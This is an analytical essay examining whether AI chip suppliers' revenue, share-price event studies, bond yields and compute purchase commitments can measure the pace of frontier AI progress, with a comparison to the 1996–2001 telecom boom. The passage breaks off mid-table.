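A correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (exactly, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly, with both rising together). Over the seven quarters in the table, Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Anthropic's revenue have a correlation of 0.95. But Nvidia's revenue has an even higher correlation, 0.98, with the number of quarters elapsed, because both go up every quarter. The 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that the two companies' revenues are linked.

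Comparing growth rates removes most of this effect. The correlation between Nvidia's quarterly growth and Anthropic's is −0.33, so Nvidia tended to grow slightly more slowly when Anthropic grew faster. Six pairs of growth rates are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the 0.95 correlation is not evidence that the two companies speed up and slow down together.

The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold described this problem in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974). They generated pairs of unrelated random series that drifted over time, as many economic series do. Standard statistical tests found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time, when they should have found one only 5% of the time.

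Comparing only growth rates can miss a long-run connection between two series, because they can move together over many years while their quarterly changes look unrelated. Economists have tests for such connections, but the tests need far more than seven quarters of data.

### A small forecast, and the trouble with lags

The 2025 figures are enough for a rough prediction of 2026. The capability record rose about 12 points in 2025, from 143 to 155, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 75%. Suppose the index gains points in proportion to the logarithm of revenue growth, so that every doubling of revenue adds the same number of points. Nvidia's revenue rose another 73% over the next three quarters, which gives:

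predicted gain = 12 × ln(1.73) ÷ ln(1.75) = 11.7 points

That puts the record at about 167 at the end of September 2026, compared with an actual record of 169. The next table repeats the calculation with earlier Nvidia revenue, in case chips take time to affect models, and with Anthropic's revenue, which Cape Fear Advisors traces back to $197 million a quarter at the end of 2024.

| What the forecast uses | Predicted record (actual: 169) |
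|---|---|
| No revenue figures, only the index's 2025 pace | 164 |
| Nvidia revenue, same quarter | 167 |
| Nvidia revenue, one quarter earlier | 168 |
| Nvidia revenue, two quarters earlier | 171 |
| Nvidia revenue, three quarters earlier | 165 |
| Anthropic revenue, same quarter | 166 |

Every forecast that used revenue was more accurate than the one that assumed 2025's pace would continue. This mildly supports the idea that revenue tracks the pace of development, because revenue growth correctly indicated faster progress. But Epoch AI's longer-run trend of 14 points a year, which uses no revenue data, would have given a forecast of between 165 and 166, about as accurate as the one based on Anthropic's revenue.

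The forecasts are also too close to rank, because most of their errors are within the 3-point uncertainty of a single model's score. Nvidia's revenue with a one-quarter lag gave the closest forecast, but choosing that lag now would mean selecting it because we already know it worked.

Longer lags leave even less data. Seven quarters give six growth rates. A two-quarter lag leaves only four pairs, and with four pairs the correlation must be at least 0.95 to pass the usual 5% test. A four-quarter lag leaves two pairs, and because a straight line always passes through two points, the correlation is 1 or −1 whatever the data. Trying many lags also makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent lags, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

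Cape Fear Advisors ran into the same limits when it tried to project Anthropic's revenue from its prospectus. It projected about $82 billion for the next year if the third quarter's slowdown continued, but at least $193 billion with every growth rate it measured from the filing.

### What else chip revenue measures

Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from buyers outside frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The rest ran less advanced language models, image and video generators, scientific models and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements shown to people online. Recommender systems may have taken about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025. Doubling OpenAI's compute from 12% of the world's total would have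 raised that total by only 12%, and a slump in online advertising could easily have hidden a change of that size in Nvidia's sales.

Compute can also move between developers without a new chip sale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second xAI data centre. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Nvidia had already sold those chips, so the rental would add to Nvidia's revenue only if xAI bought replacements.

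Nvidia's revenue also doesn't include Google's TPUs. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 1 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than three times the capacity of Colossus 1.

Developers also buy compute to serve existing models to customers. Suppose a developer uses a third of its compute for this, close to the upper limit for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If customer use tripled and each request took as much computing as before, the developer would need two-thirds more compute in total. Its suppliers' revenue would jump even though its next model would not arrive any sooner.

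Some of this dilution may fade as OpenAI and Anthropic take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI calculates that their share could reach about 80% within five years at recent growth rates. Supplier revenue would then depend much more on frontier developers, and a relationship estimated from 2025 data would be out of date.

### Chip growth slowed, but capability growth did not

The strongest evidence that supplier revenue doesn't track the pace of development comes from a longer period. Nvidia's financial years run from February to January, so they roughly match the calendar years in this table. The capability column uses Epoch AI's trend lines for 2023 and 2024, and gains in the record after that.

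| Period | Nvidia data-centre revenue | Computing power of chips sold | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.2-fold | About 6-fold | 6 points a year |
| 2024 | 2.4-fold | About 2.5-fold | 6 points a year, then 14 from September |
| 2025 | 1.7-fold | About 2.5-fold | 12 points |
| Latest year, to autumn 2026 | 2.1-fold | About 2.5-fold | 19 points |

From 2023 to 2025, revenue growth fell every year while capability growth roughly doubled. Under the forecasting rule used above, index gains are proportional to the logarithm of growth in computing power sold, so a slowdown from 6-fold to 2.5-fold growth should have cut them by about half, from 6 points a year to 3. They rose to 14 instead. Revenue and capability growth both sped up in 2026, but one year of agreement doesn't outweigh the earlier years when they moved in opposite directions.

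A long lag between supplier revenue and progress doesn't seem to fit the evidence either. Developers may have needed the H100s they rented in 2023 to create the reasoning models that appeared from September 2024, which would suggest a lag of about 18 months. In that case, slower supplier revenue growth in 2024 should have led to slower progress between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the capability record rose 19 points in the year to September 2026, faster than in 2025.

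A better explanation is that growth in total chip sales slowed while frontier developers kept expanding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It grew about fourfold each year, even as Nvidia's growth declined. This fits the idea that compute drives progress, but it counts against using suppliers' total revenue to measure progress, because that revenue did not reflect OpenAI's steady growth.

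Steady compute growth still can't explain why capabilities sped up. The obvious candidate is reasoning models, which developers could adopt without a surge in chip sales. Part of the acceleration could also come from the index itself, if a point in 2023 represented more progress than a point does now, but the change in scale would have to be very large to make a halving in pace look like a doubling.

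### Results that would settle the question

To test this convincingly, a forecaster would have to fix the lag in advance and publish predictions before each set of results. They could announce now, for example, that supplier revenue leads the capability index by two quarters. Supplier revenue would then have to predict index gains better than a straight trend line, developer revenue or developer profit, and also predict a change in trend. If Nvidia's growth halved for reasons other than trade rules, prices or competition from TPUs, and capability gains slowed two quarters later, that would be stronger evidence than several more years of both series rising.

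The claim would fail if supplier revenue slumped for a year while capability gains continued at the same pace, or if progress stalled while suppliers kept growing. Something close to the first case happened from 2023 to 2025, when revenue growth slowed but sales never fell. If developer revenue predicted capability just as well, there would still be reason to use revenue rather than profit, but no reason to use suppliers' revenue rather than developers'.

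Even a correlation of 0.5 between growth rates needs about 16 quarterly pairs to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and Anthropic's accounts won't provide that many until early 2029.

Comparing developers could produce evidence sooner. For example, if most of the AI capacity that Oracle added in the summer of 2026 went to OpenAI, and OpenAI's rivals expanded more slowly, the claim that supplier revenue tracks the pace of development predicts that OpenAI's models will improve faster than theirs over the following year.

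## Testing with share prices and bond yields

Seven quarters of accounts are too few to show whether supplier revenue follows the pace of AI development. Share prices provide an observation every trading day, or about 63 a quarter. They also reflect the profits investors expect a company to make over many years. If investors conclude from a new model that developers will need more chips, Nvidia's shares can rise within days, long before any new orders appear in its accounts.

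Share prices are also evidence of who captures the returns. If investors expect suppliers to keep most of the gains from better AI, good news about AI should add more to suppliers' value than to developers'. But prices reflect only investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

### How an event study works

An event study tests whether a piece of news moved a price by more than would otherwise be expected. The usual method has five steps:

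1. Choose an event and find the day investors learned about it.
2. Choose a window around that day, such as one day before to five days after.
3. Use earlier data to estimate how the share normally moves with the whole market. Economists call the slope of this relationship beta. A share with a beta of 2 typically falls 2% when the market falls 1%.
4. Subtract the return that the market's movement would predict from the share's actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
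5. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual random movements, or average it over many similar events.

The formula is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. Over a day or two it is close to zero.

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% in one trading day, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia's beta was 2, the market's fall would account for a 3.0% drop, leaving an abnormal return of −14.0%. With a beta of 1, the abnormal return would be −15.5%, so the exact beta makes little difference here.

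If Nvidia's abnormal return usually varied by about 2.5 percentage points a day, a fall of 14 points was more than five times the usual variation and almost certainly not chance. But the calculation doesn't identify the cause. If two pieces of news about Nvidia arrive in the same window, the abnormal return combines their effects, which is called confounding.

### After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compares how investors reacted to two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and charged $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Market prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after investors had seen early adoption figures and outside analyses. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and investors reacted almost immediately.

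| Share or index | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets R1's release as news about how much computing AI needs. If a developer could train and run a leading model far more cheaply than analysts had assumed, the analysts' forecasts of chip sales were too high.

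Kimi K3 gave investors much less reason to expect lower demand for chips. Its price per token was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens than most models, so running the same set of tests cost only 29% less. Taboga therefore interprets the release as news of another competitor. Until then, Zhipu had offered the best model with freely available weights, and it had few other businesses. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but their shares moved by between −1.3% and +3.9%.

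With a beta of 2, the same calculation as before gives Nvidia an abnormal return of only −1.6% over two trading days, well within its usual random movements. This supports the idea that Kimi K3 was not mainly news about Nvidia. Zhipu would need a different benchmark, but no ordinary market movement would explain its 35% fall.

Taboga warns against treating any of these returns as the effect of a model release. Both windows fell when many companies were reporting earnings. In July 2026, investors were already reassessing chip companies, and the conflict between the US and Iran was escalating. This other news could have made the reactions look larger or smaller than they were.

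Demand for accelerators did not fall after R1. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, and weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Cheaper models led people to use more AI, and newer models needed more tokens for each task. Anyone who sold Nvidia shares because they expected chip demand to shrink was wrong, though demand might have grown even faster without R1.

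R1 is also a reason not to use supplier share prices to measure the pace of development. More efficient methods should speed up development, but Nvidia's shares fell abnormally because investors thought suppliers would sell less. Shares in Amazon and Meta, which buy many chips, rose slightly in the same window. This fits the idea that cheaper AI would move money from chipmakers to their customers.

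### Which companies gain when AI use grows

Two events are too few to establish a pattern. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses a much larger sample, 380 trillion tokens that customers bought through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technical than average.

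Their "AI factor" combines the weekly growth of tokens, spending and active users into one number, weighted to capture as much of the three measures' shared movement as possible. For each company, they estimate how strongly its shares moved with this factor over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Each week they sort about 3,400 companies by this estimate into five equal groups and compare the groups' returns the following week.

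Over 108 weeks, the most exposed group earned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the least exposed. If the gap were the same every week, it would compound to about 37% a year before trading costs.

The gap widened around the release of new models. In the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. This fell to 0.9%, and became less statistically certain, after adjusting for characteristics such as company size and recent share performance. Some of the total gain came before the releases, perhaps because news had leaked. A gap of 34.3 basis points remained when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with these releases.

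Averaging over many events makes such small effects easier to detect. If random news moves the gap by 4 percentage points around a single release, it moves the average of 29 independent releases by about 0.7 points.

#### Chip shares explain part of the gap

Chip shares rose sharply during these two years, so the most exposed companies might simply have been chipmakers. To check this, Borri and colleagues remeasured each company's exposure while holding semiconductor share movements constant. The gap fell to 35.0 basis points a week, significant only at the 10% level. When they also adjusted for the other characteristics, the gap was 26.0 basis points and no longer statistically significant.

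Borri and colleagues got a stronger result when they kept the original groups and removed the part of the gap that moved with technology shares, semiconductor shares or a basket of AI funds. At least 52.6 basis points of the gap remained in each case. Returns on chip shares therefore don't fully explain the original result, although movements in common with chip shares did help determine which companies counted as exposed.

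The industry results also show exposure well beyond the supply chain. Retail had the highest average exposure, and high technology's average was close to zero. Healthcare and non-durable goods, such as food and cosmetics, had negative exposure.

Suppliers appear at both ends of the ranking of individual companies. The S&P 500 companies with the highest exposure include Western Digital, which makes data storage, and the power generator NRG. But the chip companies AMD and ON Semiconductor are among those with the most negative exposure. AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, ranks first.

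The results give little support to the idea that investors see suppliers as the only companies with much to gain from AI. But these rankings don't show that AI has little effect on chipmakers' profits. The method removes movements that a company shares with the whole market, and Nvidia is large enough to move the market itself. The AI factor also measures the use of AI rather than its development.

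The 60.4-point gap also does not measure how much value the exposed companies capture. Investors may have earned it as compensation for risk, or AI may have repeatedly turned out better for these companies than investors expected. In the second case, the gap could disappear once investors' expectations catch up.

### What faster AI should do to interest rates

Share prices depend on expected profits and on how investors value future payments. Government bonds pay fixed amounts, so they help separate the two. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it is repaid. When the bond's price rises, its yield falls.

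Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that investors who expect transformative AI should demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect it to kill them also have little reason to save. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

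A simplified version of the theory is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected consumption growth − an allowance for uncertainty

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2 and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 5% a year, the real interest rate should rise by 6 percentage points. Greater uncertainty pushes the rate down, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income.

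In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Their later work gives the theory some support outside AI, finding that countries with higher growth expectations tend to have higher medium-term real rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This could matter if AI mainly creates new products. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to be on sale in 2040 might save more today to pay for it, even if they also expect to be richer by then.

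### What bond yields did around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields changed when developers released major models. According to MIT Sloan, the first version used 15 release dates. The current version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

Long-term US government yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities the average fall was more than 10 basis points. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

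To check whether this was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4%, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days on either side it was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

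Overlapping windows are a serious problem for the longer test. It includes 16 release dates in 2025, each with a 61-day window. That makes 976 window days in a year with about 250 trading days, so the average trading day falls in about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases' effects statistically by assuming that they are similar and add together, but one release may matter much more than another.

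They also used forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to judge what each release showed about progress. At the time of 17 releases, forecasters moved their estimated arrival date for general AI earlier. Yields fell mainly around those releases. Yield changes around the other 13 were smaller and not statistically significant.

Yields fell, but the simplest prediction from Chow and colleagues' argument is that news of AI coming sooner should raise them. Under the simple theory with γ at 2, the fall would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points.

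Neither explanation fits very well with a release that made forecasters expect faster progress. The implied changes are also large in total. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the original study's estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%.

### Open models changed the result

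The original sample consisted almost entirely of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Björkegren added more open models, including Meta's Llama, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases but rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When he combined them, the effect was close to zero.

The difference between open and closed models held up better in his checks than the rise around open releases did. He found no consistent difference by a model's performance or, among open models, by whether a Chinese company made it. Open and closed models might differ because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow money for their own AI systems. The difference could also be a coincidence, because both groups are small.

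His results partly conflict with the current version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. They find that yields fell mainly when Metaculus forecasters expected faster progress, while he finds no consistent link between yield movements and changes in those forecasts. The two studies cover different models and dates, and neither includes enough releases to settle the disagreement.

### Why the theory and the evidence seem to conflict

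The findings conflict partly because Chow and colleagues' argument is mainly about the level of interest rates over several decades, while the event studies measure small changes over a few weeks. Investors could think transformative AI is unlikely and still revise their view slightly after each release. But this difference doesn't explain why yields fell after news of faster progress.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that don't require investors to expect slower growth:

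- **Unequal gains:** AI could make shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Those people would save more, which would lower yields even if the economy grew faster.
- **More savings:** Wealthy households save a large part of their income. If they receive most of the gains from AI, their demand for bonds could push yields down.
- **Safer government debt:** Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. Investors might then accept a lower yield because the government would be more likely to repay its debts comfortably.

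Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model suggests that it played little part. Their data can't distinguish among the other explanations.

If the explanation based on unequal gains is right, bond yields depend partly on who captures the returns from AI. Yields could fall if most of the returns went to the owners of a few chip companies, but rise if the same growth were spread across all households. A change in yields alone therefore doesn't show whether investors have changed their minds about how fast AI will develop or about who will benefit.

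### Nvidia's record quarter and falling shares

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported the record revenue and operating profit described earlier. By the end of that week its shares had fallen 23%, cutting its market value by about $900 billion, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026).

Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had abruptly resigned the week before the results (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation*, Fox Business). The board ruled out his return on the day of the results (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*). Investors were also dealing with reports of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia posts strong earnings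 amid Jensen Huang exit, reported SEC probe*, Axios).

Three days later, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues. Nvidia's shares closed down 14.01% that day, at $125.53 (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). Reuters did not know which issues the SEC was examining, and many such investigations end without action.

The table applies a beta of 2 to the days after the results.

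| Date in November | Main news | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | First trading day after the results | −2.9% | – | – |
| 19 | Shares fall across the market | −3.3% | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| 20 | Reuters reports the accounting inquiry | −14.0% | About −3% | About −8% |

Nvidia fell on 19 November, but slightly less than the market's fall would predict. On 20 November, the market could account for about 6 points of the 14-point drop. The inquiry probably explains much of the rest, although a single day's return can't prove it.

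The change in Nvidia's share price on the first day after the results is no easier to interpret. Revenue was about 6% higher than analysts had expected, and the shares rose almost 3% before the market opened, according to Dark Nakano (2026), in *NVIDIA*. They then closed lower. Investors were weighing strong sales against a new leadership team and the reported investigation, so the price change doesn't measure their reaction to the sales.

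The resignation and the inquiry can't explain the whole decline either. Nvidia's shares had already fallen for five weeks in a row before Huang resigned, and the week of the results was their seventh straight weekly loss. Lower expectations for AI spending might explain some of the earlier losses, but so might the wider fall in share prices, which had taken American indexes to seven-month lows by 19 November.

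Nvidia's share price was a badly misleading measure of the pace of AI between its October peak and 20 November. The shares fell 48%, while Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled in a year and Anthropic released the model that set a new capability record.

The accounting inquiry could matter more than the change of leadership to anyone who uses Nvidia's revenue as evidence, because tests based on its past sales figures would have to be repeated if Nvidia had to correct them. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) also reports the inquiry. There is no public evidence so far that the figures are wrong.

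### Comparing Nvidia with Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so a large American company whose main business is frontier AI now has a daily share price. Before that, the closest substitutes were futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. After Kimi K3's release, these contracts fell 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI, but Taboga warns that too few people may trade them for their prices to be very informative.

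Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above its IPO price of $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Nvidia fell 3.3% the same day, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. These two price moves alone do not show that investors had begun to favour developers over suppliers.

But the 17% gain mostly shows that Anthropic sold its shares for less than investors were willing to pay. The first trade was at $111.50, so anyone who bought then had lost 13% by the end of the day. Anthropic's shares therefore did much better or much worse than Nvidia's that day, depending on whether the change is measured from the IPO price or the first trade. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, adds that the session took place during a general fall in share prices.

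Daily closing prices will allow fairer comparisons. From late February 2027, researchers will be able to estimate Anthropic's exposure over 13 weeks, as Borri and colleagues do for other companies. That is almost two years before its quarterly accounts could provide a reasonable test of growth rates.

Comparisons of how suppliers' and developers' shares respond to AI news should use changes in dollar value rather than percentages. If good news about AI raised the shares of a $3 trillion supplier by 2% and those of a $1 trillion developer by 5%, the supplier would gain $60 billion and the developer $50 billion. The developer's percentage gain would be larger, but investors would expect more of the additional profit to go to the supplier.

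The calculation also has to allow for suppliers that own shares in developers. If Amazon owned 10% of the developer in this example, its stake would gain $5 billion even if investors expected no extra profit from its cloud business. Adding that gain to the developer's $50 billion would count it twice.

Another release like R1, with a new method that sharply reduced the computing needed for a given result, would be especially informative. If Nvidia's abnormal return was negative and Anthropic's was positive, investors would probably expect developers to keep much of the saving. If both were negative, investors might expect competition to pass the saving on to users, or the new method to help Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

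## What supplier orders, prices and profits say about speed, and do to it

Share prices show what investors expect, while orders and contracts show what companies have promised to buy. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Contracts signed this year therefore provide evidence about next year's development that this year's revenue can't.

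The table lists the main signals, starting with those that look the least far ahead.

| Signal | Latest figure | How far ahead it looks | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue forecast for this quarter | $130bn, plus or minus 3% | January 2027 | Not binding |
| Nvidia's growth forecast for its next financial year | About 75% | January 2028 | Not binding |
| Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers | $279bn in July 2026 | Mostly to January 2029 | Binding on Nvidia |
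| GE Vernova's gas turbine orders and reservations | About 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | About four years | Firm for orders, less so for reservations |
| AWS's backlog of signed contracts | About $578bn | Anthropic's part runs to 2036 | Binding once Amazon delivers |
| Anthropic's purchases and leases | $900.9bn | 2045 | Varies by contract |

Adding these figures together would count the same demand several times. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic's commitments to Amazon make up about 19% of the AWS backlog. OpenAI has committed about $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. If most of that is still to be spent, the two developers account for more than a third of the backlog. Turbine orders are the weakest guide to AI, because many turbines will go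 to ordinary utilities.

Nvidia's forecasts aren't binding, but they have given analysts new information. Analysts expected its revenue to grow 44% in the next financial year until Nvidia forecast about 70%, according to Kyal's *Nvidia postQ* (2026). Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November, crediting stronger demand and more help from its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). During a shortage, such a forecast partly reflects how many chips Nvidia expects it can get made.

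Nvidia has also backed its forecast with purchase commitments. If it meets its forecasts, its revenue will be about $424 billion this financial year and $741 billion the next. At its usual margin, $741 billion of products would cost about $185 billion to supply. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that by July the company had committed to buy $87 billion of supplies for next financial year, a little under half of what it would need. Its total supply commitments had jumped from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, mainly because of memory. Memory prices were rising steeply, so some of that increase reflects higher prices rather than larger orders.

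### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

Anthropic's obligations are the largest and longest of these signals. The $900.9 billion total comes from the prospectus Anthropic amended on 10 November, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to come due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $106 billion a year until 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards. Anthropic can still sign more contracts for the 2030s, so the drop doesn't mean it will need less compute then.

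Other totals are still circulating:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $276.2bn | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475bn | Cloud contracts with the main partners |
| $542–567bn | $417bn of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150bn of later capacity |
| $750bn | Cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| $895.4bn | All purchases and leases, in the 2 November version |
| $900.9bn | All purchases and leases, in the 10 November version |

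The first version of the prospectus, in October, left the overall total blank, so reporters calculated their own totals from partly overlapping figures and differed in what they included. Kahn gave the $475 billion and $750 billion totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes future TPU capacity that Anthropic leaves out of its own table. Anthropic was also still signing contracts. Rijo found that its minimum payments to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two versions.

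The amount could exceed $900.9 billion. Anthropic estimates that contracts without fixed dollar amounts could cost it another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Not all of the commitments are firm, either. Google and Amazon have the strongest contracts, because Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft hasn't delivered. About $213.8 billion of the commitments can end early or depend on conditions, such as a partner finding the money to build. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls in the first year. Next year's payments are therefore much better evidence of future compute than the headline total.

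The commitments also give a rough idea of what Anthropic expects to earn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If it still plans this way, $70.7 billion is closer to a pessimistic forecast than to an average one. But Anthropic signed most of these contracts after he said that, and it may have become less cautious since.

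### Turning dollars into gigawatts

The simplest conversion divides a year's payments by the yearly price of a gigawatt of computing:

capacity paid for = payments in the year ÷ price of one gigawatt for a year

The payments are $70.7 billion, but the price is much less certain. Epoch AI's typical site costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, including a normal return. A one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's GB300 systems would cost about $12.4 billion a year. The systems cost $37.4 billion, or $9.0 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of upfront cost, and the building, electricity and other costs add about $3.4 billion. The last row adds 20% in case providers charge more than their costs.

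| Price assumption | Price of a gigawatt for a year | Capacity paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Typical site, at cost | $8.5bn | 8.3 gigawatts |
| GB300 site, at cost | $12.4bn | 5.7 gigawatts |
| GB300 site, plus 20% | $14.9bn | 4.7 gigawatts |

The highest estimate is almost twice the lowest, even though the payment is the same in every row. Late deliveries would reduce the capacity Anthropic can use, and new short-term deals would increase it. Some contracts specify power directly, which avoids the price problem. For example, Cape Fear Advisors lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

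Growth is easier to estimate than the level, because an error in the price affects both years. Anthropic's compute bill for the year to September 2026 was about $22 billion, and the payments it has committed to make in the coming year would more than triple that. If the bill kept growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has been, it would reach about $87 billion. The commitments cover four-fifths of that amount, so they are a useful forecast for the coming year, although payments and accounting expenses don't always fall in the same period.

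The method works badly for minimum payments. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year, which would pay for 1.3 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price. But the deal gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts. Amazon's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but probably not by a factor of four, so Anthropic would have to pay much more than the minimum to use all 5 gigawatts.

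Old commitments can also badly understate later ones when a company is growing this quickly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Global Data Center Hub.

### The telecom boom of 1996 to 2001

Orders, loans and forecasts in the American telecom industry all rose until shortly before it collapsed. In 1996, Congress opened local telephone markets to competition, and many new companies borrowed money to build networks. In 1998, the US Commerce Department repeated a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would be more than twelvefold growth a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. A company that built for two years of growth at the popular rate would have had about forty times the capacity it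 needed.

Equipment makers lent their customers the money to keep buying. By 2000, Lucent had promised about $8 billion in such financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. It had offered up to $2 billion to one borrower, Winstar, a young telecom company that went bankrupt in April 2001.

Forecasts were no better. In December 2000, Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, still expected its sales to grow by about 50%. In the quarter to April 2001, its sales fell 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of surplus inventory.

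None of the signals in the first table would have given much warning. Cisco's forecast was wrong, and it lost money on what it had ordered from its suppliers. Lucent lent customers the money to buy its products, so the sales that looked like evidence of demand partly reflected Lucent's own optimism.

The comparison with AI is mixed:

| | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing capacity | Most new long-distance fibre was unused | Customers use 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs |
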